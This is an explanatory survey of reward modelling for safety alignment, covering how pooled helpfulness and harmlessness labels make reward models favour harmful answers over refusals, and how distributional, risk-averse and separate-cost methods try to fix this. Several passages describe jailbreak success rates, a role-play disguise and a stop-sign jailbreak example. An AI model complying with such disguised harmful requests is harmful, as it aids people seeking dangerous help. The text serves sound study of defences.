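Siththaranjan and colleagues describe four sources of hidden context, meaning factors that affect labellers' choices but are missing from the training data. These include unobserved variables, such as the date of a comparison, and merging data that labellers judged by different objectives, as in HH-RLHF. Labellers may also want different things. The paper imagines a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students.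 Trained on the pooled labels, the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although the information would be very useful to poorer students and only a slight inconvenience to the others.

The fourth source is human error. A labeller's momentary misjudgement affects the label and leaves no other trace. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example from public safety data in which a refusal is labelled the worse answer. The labeller could have made a mistake or could have been judging helpfulness, and the label doesn't show which.

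People weigh helpfulness and safety differently, so asking each labeller to combine both in one judgement doesn't remove the problem. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers agreed on 61.65% of combined judgements, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that some hidden context is harmless. If it adds independent random noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks answers by expected utility, their average value over all hidden contexts. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this noise condition. Competing aims violate it because switching from helpfulness to harmlessness changes the value of a harmful answer far more than that of a refusal.

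### The Borda count theorem

When the noise is not so well behaved, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to the other answers. For $n$ possible answers to a prompt,

$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

where the comparison of an answer with itself counts as one half. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that Bradley-Terry learning gives $y_1$ a higher score than $y_2$ exactly when $BC(y_1) > BC(y_2)$. It assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

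The shortest proof is in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training minimises a loss, so at the best scores the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the Bradley-Terry loss this condition is

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $y$ against all the answers, and the right side is the number $y$ actually gets, which is $n$ times its Borda count. Replacing $r(y)$ on the left with a variable $t$ gives a function that is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$. One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's work on such comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed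 in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO's implicit reward also ranks answers by Borda count.

Borda count and expected utility can disagree even when a majority of labels favours the answer with higher expected utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with three options:

| Option | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
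| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. B beats C 90% of the time, and this large margin over the weakest option is enough to rank B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is the result of replacing each utility with the answer's percentile among all the answers in that context, then averaging over contexts. This discards the size of the utilities. Option A's utility of 10 counts only as a first place, and would count the same if it were 4 or 4,000. They note that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences may be dangerous. It is much less attractive when the extreme value is a serious harm.

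### Why comparisons cannot recover expected utility

A different training formula would not solve this, because the labels lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with an example involving two options. Option A is always worth 0. In one world, option B is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 1. In another world, it is worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, so its expected utility is −1. Labellers prefer B half the time in both worlds. Any method that uses only the comparisons must therefore rank the options the same way in both, and will be wrong in one of them however much data it has.

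In this proof, labellers always choose the option they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of how people choose, as long as the labels are anonymous. The result therefore still holds when choices are noisy, even though a stronger preference would then produce more consistent choices, which might seem to reveal its strength.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average utility. In their model, utilities range from 0 to 1, and labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with those utilities multiplied by $k$. A larger $k$ makes their choices more consistent. If each person makes only one comparison, every training method has some population for which it achieves at most about $2/k$ of the best possible average utility, or about a fifth when $k = 10$. This is a worst case,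 and typical losses could be much smaller.

More information about the labellers helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. For data with two aims, this would work only if each person kept to the same aim in both comparisons. It would be easier to record the aim behind each comparison, as methods that score harm separately do.

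### A refusal and two harmful answers

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful request. Suppose there are three answers: a refusal R, a harmful but useful answer J, and an answer H that is more harmful and less useful than J. Half the labels follow helpfulness, which ranks the answers J, H, R from best to worst, and the other half follow harmlessness, which ranks them R, J, H. The utilities below are invented, but they fit these rankings.

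| Answer | Helpfulness utility | Harm utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| J | 2 | −10 | −4 | 0.67 |
| H | 1 | −20 | −9.5 | 0.33 |

J and R tie because each wins under one aim. But J beats H under both aims, while R beats H only under harmlessness. J therefore has the highest Borda count, and the reward model prefers it to R, the refusal, although R has the highest expected utility. This reward is misspecified by Xie and colleagues' definition, even though every labeller followed the instructions perfectly.

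Solving the equation from the proof gives scores of about 0.76 for J, 0 for R and −0.76 for H. With these scores, the reward model predicts that labellers will choose J over R 68% of the time, but they are evenly split. If a reference model refuses 20% of the time and otherwise answers with J, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ refuses only about 10% of the time, even though half the labels were about avoiding harm.

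If the harm were ten times worse, with harm utilities of −100 for J and −200 for H, the expected utility of J would fall from −4 to −49. Yet the harmlessness labellers would still rank the answers R, J, H, so the comparisons, Borda counts and scores would not change. The labels would also be the same if the harms were trivial, say −1 and −2, but J would then have an expected utility of 0.5 and be the best answer. A reward model trained on these labels therefore cannot distinguish between these cases.

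The result is much the same when the labellers are noisy. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a harm gap of 10 already leads the harmlessness labellers to choose R over J 99.995% of the time, so a gap of 100 can hardly raise that rate. The Borda counts become 0.60 for J, 0.56 for R and 0.33 for H. J still ranks first, even though the labellers as a whole now prefer R to J in 56% of comparisons.

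The refusal, R, ranks first only if more than two thirds of the labels follow harmlessness. When a share $q$ of the labels does so, the counts are $(2.5 - q)/3$ for J and $(0.5 + 2q)/3$ for R, which are equal at $q = 2/3$. Developers can lower this threshold to one half by collecting several labels for each pair and training on the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice. But majority votes don't measure how severe a harm is either.

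Labellers who understood this would have a reason to lie. If those judging harmlessness falsely reported that J was more harmful than H, J would lose its lead and all three answers would tie at 0.50. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

### If some answers come up more often than others

Real datasets contain some pairs of answers more often than others. Shirali and colleagues showed that, if the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, the reward then follows a weighted Borda count, in which each opposing answer counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

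In the example, this makes J's count $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}w_H$, where $w_H$ is the share of H among the sampled answers, while R's count stays at $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Without H, the two would tie. Poor refusals have the opposite effect. Suppose the data also include a refusal that insults the user and that ranks below R on both aims but above J on harmlessness. R's count then rises by half that answer's share. Whether the reward model scores J or R higher therefore depends on whether the data contain more poor harmful answers or more poor refusals, not on how harmful J is.

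Public safety datasets differ greatly in how often the preferred and rejected answers are safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check pairs from two of them, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where labellers marked the safer answer even if it was unsafe, the preferred answer was unsafe in 82% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer was safe in 87% of pairs. Few pairs in either dataset set a safe preferred answer against an unsafe rejected one, which is the comparison that most directly teaches refusal.

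Near-duplicate answers matter for the same reason. Chatbots often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase of H added to the data would increase J's lead. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to test how easily Borda rankings change, with the response options as answers. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. In one of their constructed examples, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% swapped the order of the other two. The 20% figure may not carry over to chatbot answers, but there is little reason to expect their rankings to be more stable, because the answers in a pair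 often come from the same model and may resemble each other. Gölz and colleagues found that when the sampling of the two answers is correlated, the worst-case loss in average utility from RLHF has no upper limit, even for a fixed $k$.

### If the reward model cannot fit every ranking

The theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. In a real reward model, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so changing one score changes many others. This can break even the Borda count's most basic guarantee, that if every labeller prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher.

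Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that reward models can violate this guarantee when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. They treat each principle, such as helpfulness, as a voter. In the example, a reward model that violates the guarantee could score H above J, although J is better under both aims.

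This happens because fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse. The loss falls as score gaps widen, and a limited model can reduce it most by widening the gaps on comparisons that are common or involve very different answers. It can therefore misrank two answers that differ slightly and in an unusual way, even when everyone agrees which is better. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that linear reward models keep the guarantee, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared answers are spread evenly across all directions and have equal length. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents an algorithm for linear reward models that produced fewer violations of this guarantee than Bradley-Terry training.

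These proofs show that violations can occur, but not that they are common. The examples are carefully constructed, and large reward models usually adjust their features during training. Even with a linear model, three answers aren't normally enough to cause the problem, as long as the answers' features don't lie on a straight line.

A more flexible reward model can make the preference for J worse. A crude model that could not distinguish J from H would have to give them the same score, and since each ties with the refusal, all three answers would score equally. A model learns to score J above R only if it can tell J from H.

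*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a general version of this pattern. It splits a reward model's error into a part that comes from failing to distinguish answers and a part that comes from disagreements no single score can reproduce. A richer representation reduces the first part but tends to expose more of the second. On synthetic data and three real datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

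The second part of the error can arise even when every labeller is consistent. If three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that no reward can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

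One response is to replace the single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead learn a set of complete rewards, intended to include one for each group of labellers. They argue that predicting a separate range for each answer loses track of which scores belong to which group, though they accept that this matters less for single chatbot answers than for tasks with many steps. In the example, the set could contain one reward that ranks J, H, R and another that ranks R, J, H. Someone would still have to decide which to use for a harmful request.

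### If the prompt reveals the aim

In HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it, the prompt usually reveals which aim a label reflects, because the harmlessness labels come from red-teaming. The aim is therefore mostly not hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled half the data because the reward models they first trained on the original labels distinguished the types of prompt and applied the matching aim.

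When the prompt shows which aim the labels follow, the two halves of the data no longer conflict. Nearly all the labels on harmful requests are based on harmlessness, so $q$ is close to 1 for those requests and the refusal ranks first. This helps explain why Bai and colleagues had some success training one reward model on both kinds of data. It also suggests that a reward model trained on the original labels might well have had a lower jailbreak rate than the 25.1% measured after relabelling.

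But the protection depends on the reward model detecting a harmful request, and many jailbreaks disguise the request. Suppose the reward model scores answers to a plainly harmful request as though 95% of labels followed harmlessness. The refusal then has a Borda count of 0.80, against 0.52 for J. If a role-play story makes the request look more ordinary and this implied share drops to 60%, J leads by 0.63 to 0.57. This mechanism is a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training a reward model on the original labels and comparing its scores for the same answers with and without the disguise.

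## Experiments with reward models that predict a range of scores

A single score hides disagreement between labellers, because an answer that all of them find mediocre can get the same score as one that half find excellent and half find dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, a method they call distributional preference learning. The distribution should show how much an answer's value depends on the hidden context, so a helpful but harmful answer should get a wide distribution. Developers can then penalise wide distributions without knowing which aim any labeller had in mind.

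### Learning a distribution from comparisons

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each answer $y$ a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$, and treats its score as a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the probability that a draw for $y_1$ exceeds an independent draw for $y_2$:

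$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_1)^2 + \sigma(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice.

If a harmful answer J has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a refusal R has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that labellers will choose J 68% of the time. If J's standard deviation were also 0.3, the prediction would be 88%. A wider distribution thus lets the model account for inconsistent labels without moving the two means closer together. But the model can't learn from a single pair which answer has the wider distribution, because swapping the two standard deviations leaves the prediction unchanged. It needs further comparisons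 involving each answer or others like it.

The categorical version drops the assumption of a normal distribution. It uses ten evenly spaced values $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives each answer a probability for each value. If the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid y_w)\, p(u_j \mid y_l)\, c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. This version can represent a split opinion directly, with half the probability near 0 and half near 1. To keep training stable, the researchers added a small bonus for spreading the probabilities out.

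The first experiment used an artificial problem in which the "answers" were numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8 was worth its own value. A number $a$ of 0.8 or more was worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its expected value was still $a$. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, which ranks 0.9 and 0.4 equally. Distributional preference learning correctly gave wide distributions to the numbers above 0.8.

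To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted $r^2$, a standard statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variation between the average scores of different answers. The denominator adds the average variation within an answer's own distribution. A value of 1 would mean that the answers explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that more of it comes from hidden context. On HH-RLHF the results were:

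| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the aims lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the measure detected the conflict without any record of who was following which aim. It is much less useful to a developer who has only one dataset and nothing to compare it with. A value of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other, perhaps partly because training rewards the categorical version for predicting wide distributions.

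### Risk-averse scoring

Developers can rank answers by the mean of each predicted distribution, but this ignores the distribution's width. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried the 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. J's quantile is 1.0 − 2.33 × 1.0 = −1.33, and R's is 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.3 = −0.20, so R ranks first even though J has the higher mean. Any quantile below about the 24th percentile would also put R first.

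The paper illustrates this with a jailbreak prompt that asks for an encyclopaedia article on the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The standard reward model scored the harmful article above the refusal. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher mean, but it gave the article a higher variance too, so the refusal scored higher at the low quantile.

Risk-averse scoring can penalize good options. In the artificial problem, the numbers above 0.8 have the highest expected values, but their 0.01 quantiles are all zero, so risk-averse scoring would rank them below nearly all the others. Similarly, it could give a low score to a chatbot's answer that is very useful to some people but that others dislike for minor reasons.

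### The test on 187 pairs

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, into a standard reward model and both distributional versions. They tested every reward model on the 187 pairs of safe and harmful answers to Wei and colleagues' jailbreak prompts. To check usefulness, they measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of held-out helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model scored the labeller's choice higher. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of pairs, and the rough 95% margins below are calculated from these counts.

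| Reward model | Training data | Ranked by | Jailbreak rate | Pairs of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% ± 7 | 98 | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% ± 3 | 7 | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% ± 6 | 47 | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% ± 7 | 57 | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% ± 6 | 38 | 66.4% |
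| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% ± 7 | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% ± 5 | 25 | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. When answers were ranked by mean score, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did, though chance could explain the increases. The whole gain came from risk-averse scoring. It cut the categorical model's errors from 60 pairs to 25 without reducing its helpfulness accuracy. It also cut the mean-and-variance model's errors from 57 pairs to 38, but lowered its helpfulness accuracy by two points.

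Only the categorical model's rate is clearly lower than the standard model's. The difference is 11.8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The mean-and-variance model's rate is 4.8 points lower, but the margin on that difference is more than 8 points. These margins assume that each model scored a separate sample of pairs. All the models scored the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair could be more precise. However, Wei and colleagues applied many attacks to a small set of requests, so many pairs probably share a request and provide less information than 187 independent pairs would. The margins also leave out any variation between training runs.

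The baseline is artificial because relabelling half the data with GPT-3.5 created much of the conflict that the method then reduced. The researchers give no jailbreak rate for a standard model trained on the original labels, which is the model a developer would want to beat. The relabelling also mixed human and machine judgements. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs by the same aim as the human labeller, the two agreed only 63% of the time, so some of the disagreement in the data is between a person and a machine rather than between helpfulness and harmlessness.

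There is still a case for the design. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers may interpret the same instructions differently, with no record of which aim each labeller followed. If those differences were random, the resulting data would look much like the data in their experiment.

The pairs also leave out every attack that worked on both chatbots, which limits the result. Because the safe and harmful answers always came from different chatbots, a reward model might have responded partly to differences in style. Helpfulness accuracy doesn't directly test over-refusal. A direct test would use harmless requests that look alarming and compare a good answer to each with a refusal.

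The study's main limitation is that nobody trained a chatbot on the new scores or attacked one. Even the ideal policy might change less than the ranking suggests. If the reference model refuses 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the means in the example above would lower refusals of that request to 13%, and the quantiles would raise them to 44%. With the quantiles, the policy would still comply more often than not, even though the refusal has the higher score.

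### Which answer gets the wide distribution

Risk-averse scoring helps only if the harmful answer has the wider distribution, and the labels don't guarantee this. In the earlier example with three answers, J always beats the more harmful answer H, while the refusal R wins half its comparisons with either. A distributional model can match these labels in essentially one way: J and H have narrow distributions, with J above H, and R has a wide distribution that extends far above and below both. R then has the lowest 0.01 quantile, so risk-averse scoring ranks the refusal last.

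This is the opposite of the truth in that example, where R was worth 0 under both aims and J was worth 2 under one and −10 under the other. But the refusal moves most in the labellers' rankings, from last place under helpfulness to first under harmlessness. The loss adds to the problem by treating the two draws in a comparison as independent, although a labeller judges both answers by the same aim. If the model had the true distributions for J and H, it would predict that J wins 75% of the time, but J always wins.

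Replacing H with a second, ruder refusal reverses the result. Now J is the answer that alternates between first and last, so J gets the wide distribution and loses when answers are scored by the low quantile. Risk-averse scoring penalises whichever answer stands apart from the others in the data, whether or not it is harmful. Since the low quantile did reduce errors on the 187 pairs, harmful answers presumably tended to get the wider distributions after training on the relabelled HH-RLHF. A dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF, where the preferred answer is usually unsafe too, would be a harder test. Siththaranjan and colleagues say it is an open question when their method recovers the right distribution.

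Like a single score learned from comparisons, the distribution can't reflect how severe a harm is. It also doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is. The researchers say they model disagreement due to hidden context, not uncertainty due to limited data. If an attacker encodes a request so that the reward model misreads it, the reward model may well give the harmful answer a high mean and a narrow distribution, and the low quantile would offer no protection. The method suits jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, but there is less reason to expect it to work on those that exploit mismatched generalization.

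### Pareto-optimal preference learning

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried to represent the disagreement with a set of complete rewards. For a language model, each candidate reward is a different final layer on top of the same standard reward model, the one that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained on both kinds of data. The search begins with 1,000 random candidates and uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

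1. Shuffle the comparisons into a random order.
2. Discard every candidate that ranks the first comparison wrongly, then every remaining candidate that ranks the second wrongly, and so on. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, skip it.
3. When one candidate is left, or the comparisons run out, copy a survivor into the next generation.
4. Repeat with new shuffles until the next generation is full, then add a little random noise to every candidate.

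A shuffle that happens to begin with harmlessness comparisons favours candidates that penalise harm, while another favours those that reward helpfulness. After 100 generations, the researchers drew 100 rewards at random from the population. They ranked answers by the average of the 100 scores or, for risk-averse scoring, by the 10th percentile.

The method takes its name from Pareto optimality. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well on every comparison and better on at least one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that, with noiseless labels, the best reward for each group of labellers is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal candidate isn't necessarily the best reward for any group, because a candidate can also be Pareto-optimal by fitting an odd collection of mistaken labels, and HH-RLHF contains many mistaken labels.

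On the artificial problem with numbers, the final set contained a good reward for each outcome of the hidden coin toss. The results on the 187 pairs were:

| Method | Ranked by | Jailbreak rate | Pairs of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | Mean | 17.6% ± 5 | 33 | 66.1% |
| Pareto-optimal | 10th percentile | 15.0% ± 5 | 28 | 65.7% |
| Bayesian baseline | Mean | 28.3% ± 6 | 53 | 67.5% |
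| Bayesian baseline | 10th percentile | 27.8% ± 6 | 52 | 50.4% |

With the newer method, most of the improvement already appears when responses are scored by the mean, which gives 14 fewer errors than the standard model's 47. Risk-averse scoring with the 10th percentile removes only five more. It isn't obvious why the mean should do better than the standard model, since it doesn't penalise disagreement, and the difference could still be due to chance. The 10th-percentile result is more convincing. It is also indistinguishable from the categorical model's 25 errors, although the two methods used different degrees of risk aversion. The newer method takes less than an hour on one graphics processor once a standard reward model exists.

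This result is not an independent confirmation, because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused the earlier study's reward model and test. Any peculiarity of the relabelled data or of the 187 pairs therefore affects both papers.

The Bayesian baseline failed, although its low quantile was useful in the original work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019). The method samples many rewards, each with a frequency that depends on how well it predicts the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the video game Breakout, the low quantile exposed a policy that never released the ball. The policy got a high average score from the sampled rewards, but its 5% quantile was far below even that of a barely trained player.

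On the jailbreak pairs, switching from the mean to the 10th percentile removed only one error and lowered helpfulness accuracy to chance. The sampled rewards must have varied widely, or the percentile would have ranked answers much as the mean did. But the variation did not single out harmful answers, so using a low percentile did little to catch them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats conflicting labels as noise around one true reward.

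### Quantile reward models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) learns distributions from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave this choice some theoretical support by proving that fitting ratings by least squares recovers expected utility under hidden context.

Dorka started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the reward model that Zang and colleagues later found fragile on safety, and kept its internal layers fixed. He trained simple predictors on top of these layers to estimate 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. The loss for the quantile at level $\tau$ is $\tau$ times the error when the prediction is too low and $1-\tau$ times the error when it is too high. At the 5th percentile, an overestimate therefore adds 19 times as much loss as an underestimate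 of the same size, which pushes the prediction down until about 5% of ratings lie below it. A second network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each attribute.

However, the way the model combines attributes undermines its purpose. A wide distribution was supposed to reveal conflict between helpfulness and safety, but the model takes a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at each level, which removes that conflict and keeps only the variation within each attribute. For example, if an answer's helpfulness is certainly 1 and its safety certainly 0, with equal weights, every quantile of the combined distribution is 0.5, so the distribution has no width.

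The quantile model, ranking responses by the mean of its predicted distribution, scored 91.2 overall on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single values for its attributes, scored 90.8. On the safety section, the quantile model scored lower than ArmoRM, 91.1 to 92.2. QRM-Gemma, a later model of the same family, is one of the two reward models that ranked full compliance first on harmful requests in *Let Them Down Easy!*.

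Dorka went further than the jailbreak studies by training two policies from Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts. One received the mean of the predicted distribution as its reward. The other received $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda r}]$, which penalises low scores $r$ more heavily as $\lambda$ increases. The second, risk-averse policy had higher scores at the 5th to 25th percentiles and about the same mean. But these scores came from the reward model used in training, so the experiment shows that the policy learned to avoid low scores from that model, not whether its answers were safer.

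*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related rule from the RLHF objective. In the derivation, a hypothetical adversary can shift the predicted distribution towards low scores but incurs a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving it. The worst case is a score of $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which ranks answers exactly as Dorka's formula does when $\lambda = 1/\beta$. For a normal distribution it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. In the example with J and R, this gives 0.50 and 0.46 at $\beta = 1$, so the harmful answer still scores higher. At $\beta = 0.5$ the scores are 0 and 0.41, so the refusal scores higher. A developer who adopts risk-averse scoring therefore has to choose its strength, and a moderate setting may not change which answer ranks first.

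### Policies trained to avoid bad outcomes

No published study appears to have trained a chatbot on the low quantiles of a distributional reward model and then measured how often attacks on it succeed. Several studies have trained policies to be risk-averse in a different sense, giving each answer a single score and looking at how the scores vary across a policy's answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a policy on its worst-scoring answers using conditional value at risk, which is the average score of the worst outcomes, such as the lowest 10%.

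Focusing training on a model's worst answers can make them less harmful. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Pythia-70M, a very small model, to avoid harmful responses, and scored them so that higher numbers meant less harm. A version trained on its worst 10% of answers averaged 8.48 across its worst 20%, compared with 5.57 for a version trained on its worst 90%. Liu and colleagues also built a single policy whose risk aversion a user can adjust, and it did about as well as separately trained ones. The scores come from a learned model of harm, though another language model's judgements broadly agreed.

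Training a policy to avoid the worst-scoring outcomes can't correct a reward model that ranks answers wrongly. If the reward model scores J above the refusal R, refusals are among the worst-scoring outcomes, so the policy will refuse less.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, came closest to a test on adversarial material. They trained seven versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to shift the whole distribution of harm scores downwards, each weighting the worst outcomes differently, and compared them with a policy trained to limit only average harm. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful on prompts from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark not used in training. Five of the seven versions won more often than they lost. The best margin was about 10 points, with 30.4% wins, 20.7% losses and the rest ties, while the version that weighted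 all outcomes equally lost slightly more often than it won. These comparisons don't give an attack success rate, because the less harmful of two answers may still comply with a harmful request.

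## Scoring harm separately or against written rules

Distributional reward models are designed to detect, from inconsistent labels, that labellers had different aims. A developer who controls the labelling can record the aim instead, by asking labellers about harm and helpfulness in separate questions or by having a grader check each answer against a written policy.

In the earlier example with three answers, the harmful answer J outscored the refusal R because half the labels followed helpfulness. Suppose instead that one model learns only from helpfulness labels and gives J a score of 2, the more harmful answer H a score of 1 and R a score of 0. A second model learns only from harm labels and gives each answer a harm score, say 3 for J, 5 for H and −4 for R. If the chatbot is trained on helpfulness minus harm, R gets 4, J gets −1 and H gets −4. Helpfulness labels can't reverse this ranking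 by outnumbering the harm labels, because the harm model isn't trained on them. But R ranks first only if each point of harm counts for more than about 0.29 points of helpfulness.

Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, was an early industrial example of scoring harm separately. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score on prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, and also wherever the safety score fell below a fixed cut-off. *Safe RLHF* criticizes such schemes for requiring someone to set the balance between the two scores by hand, and proposes adjusting it during training.

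### Two labels and a limit on harm

The labellers in *Safe RLHF* first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learned from the harm comparisons and the safety marks together. If $y_1$ is the answer that the labeller found more harmful and $y_2$ the other, its loss is

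$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Unlike ordinary reward scores, these costs therefore have a meaningful zero, and a cost of −3 means that the model sees about a 5% chance that the answer is unsafe.

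The policy should then be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays at or below a limit $\ell$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \ell$$

To enforce the limit, training uses the combined reward $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, along with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm, and it changes as training goes on:

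$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} - \ell)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is a running average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the step size. In the third round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1, with $\alpha = 0.04$ and a limit of −3. If the average cost is −1, the policy is 2 points over the limit, so $\ln \lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08 and $\lambda$ becomes 1.083. Cost then has 52% of the weight in the combined reward, up from 50%. If the average cost were −5 instead, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.923 and helpfulness would count for more.

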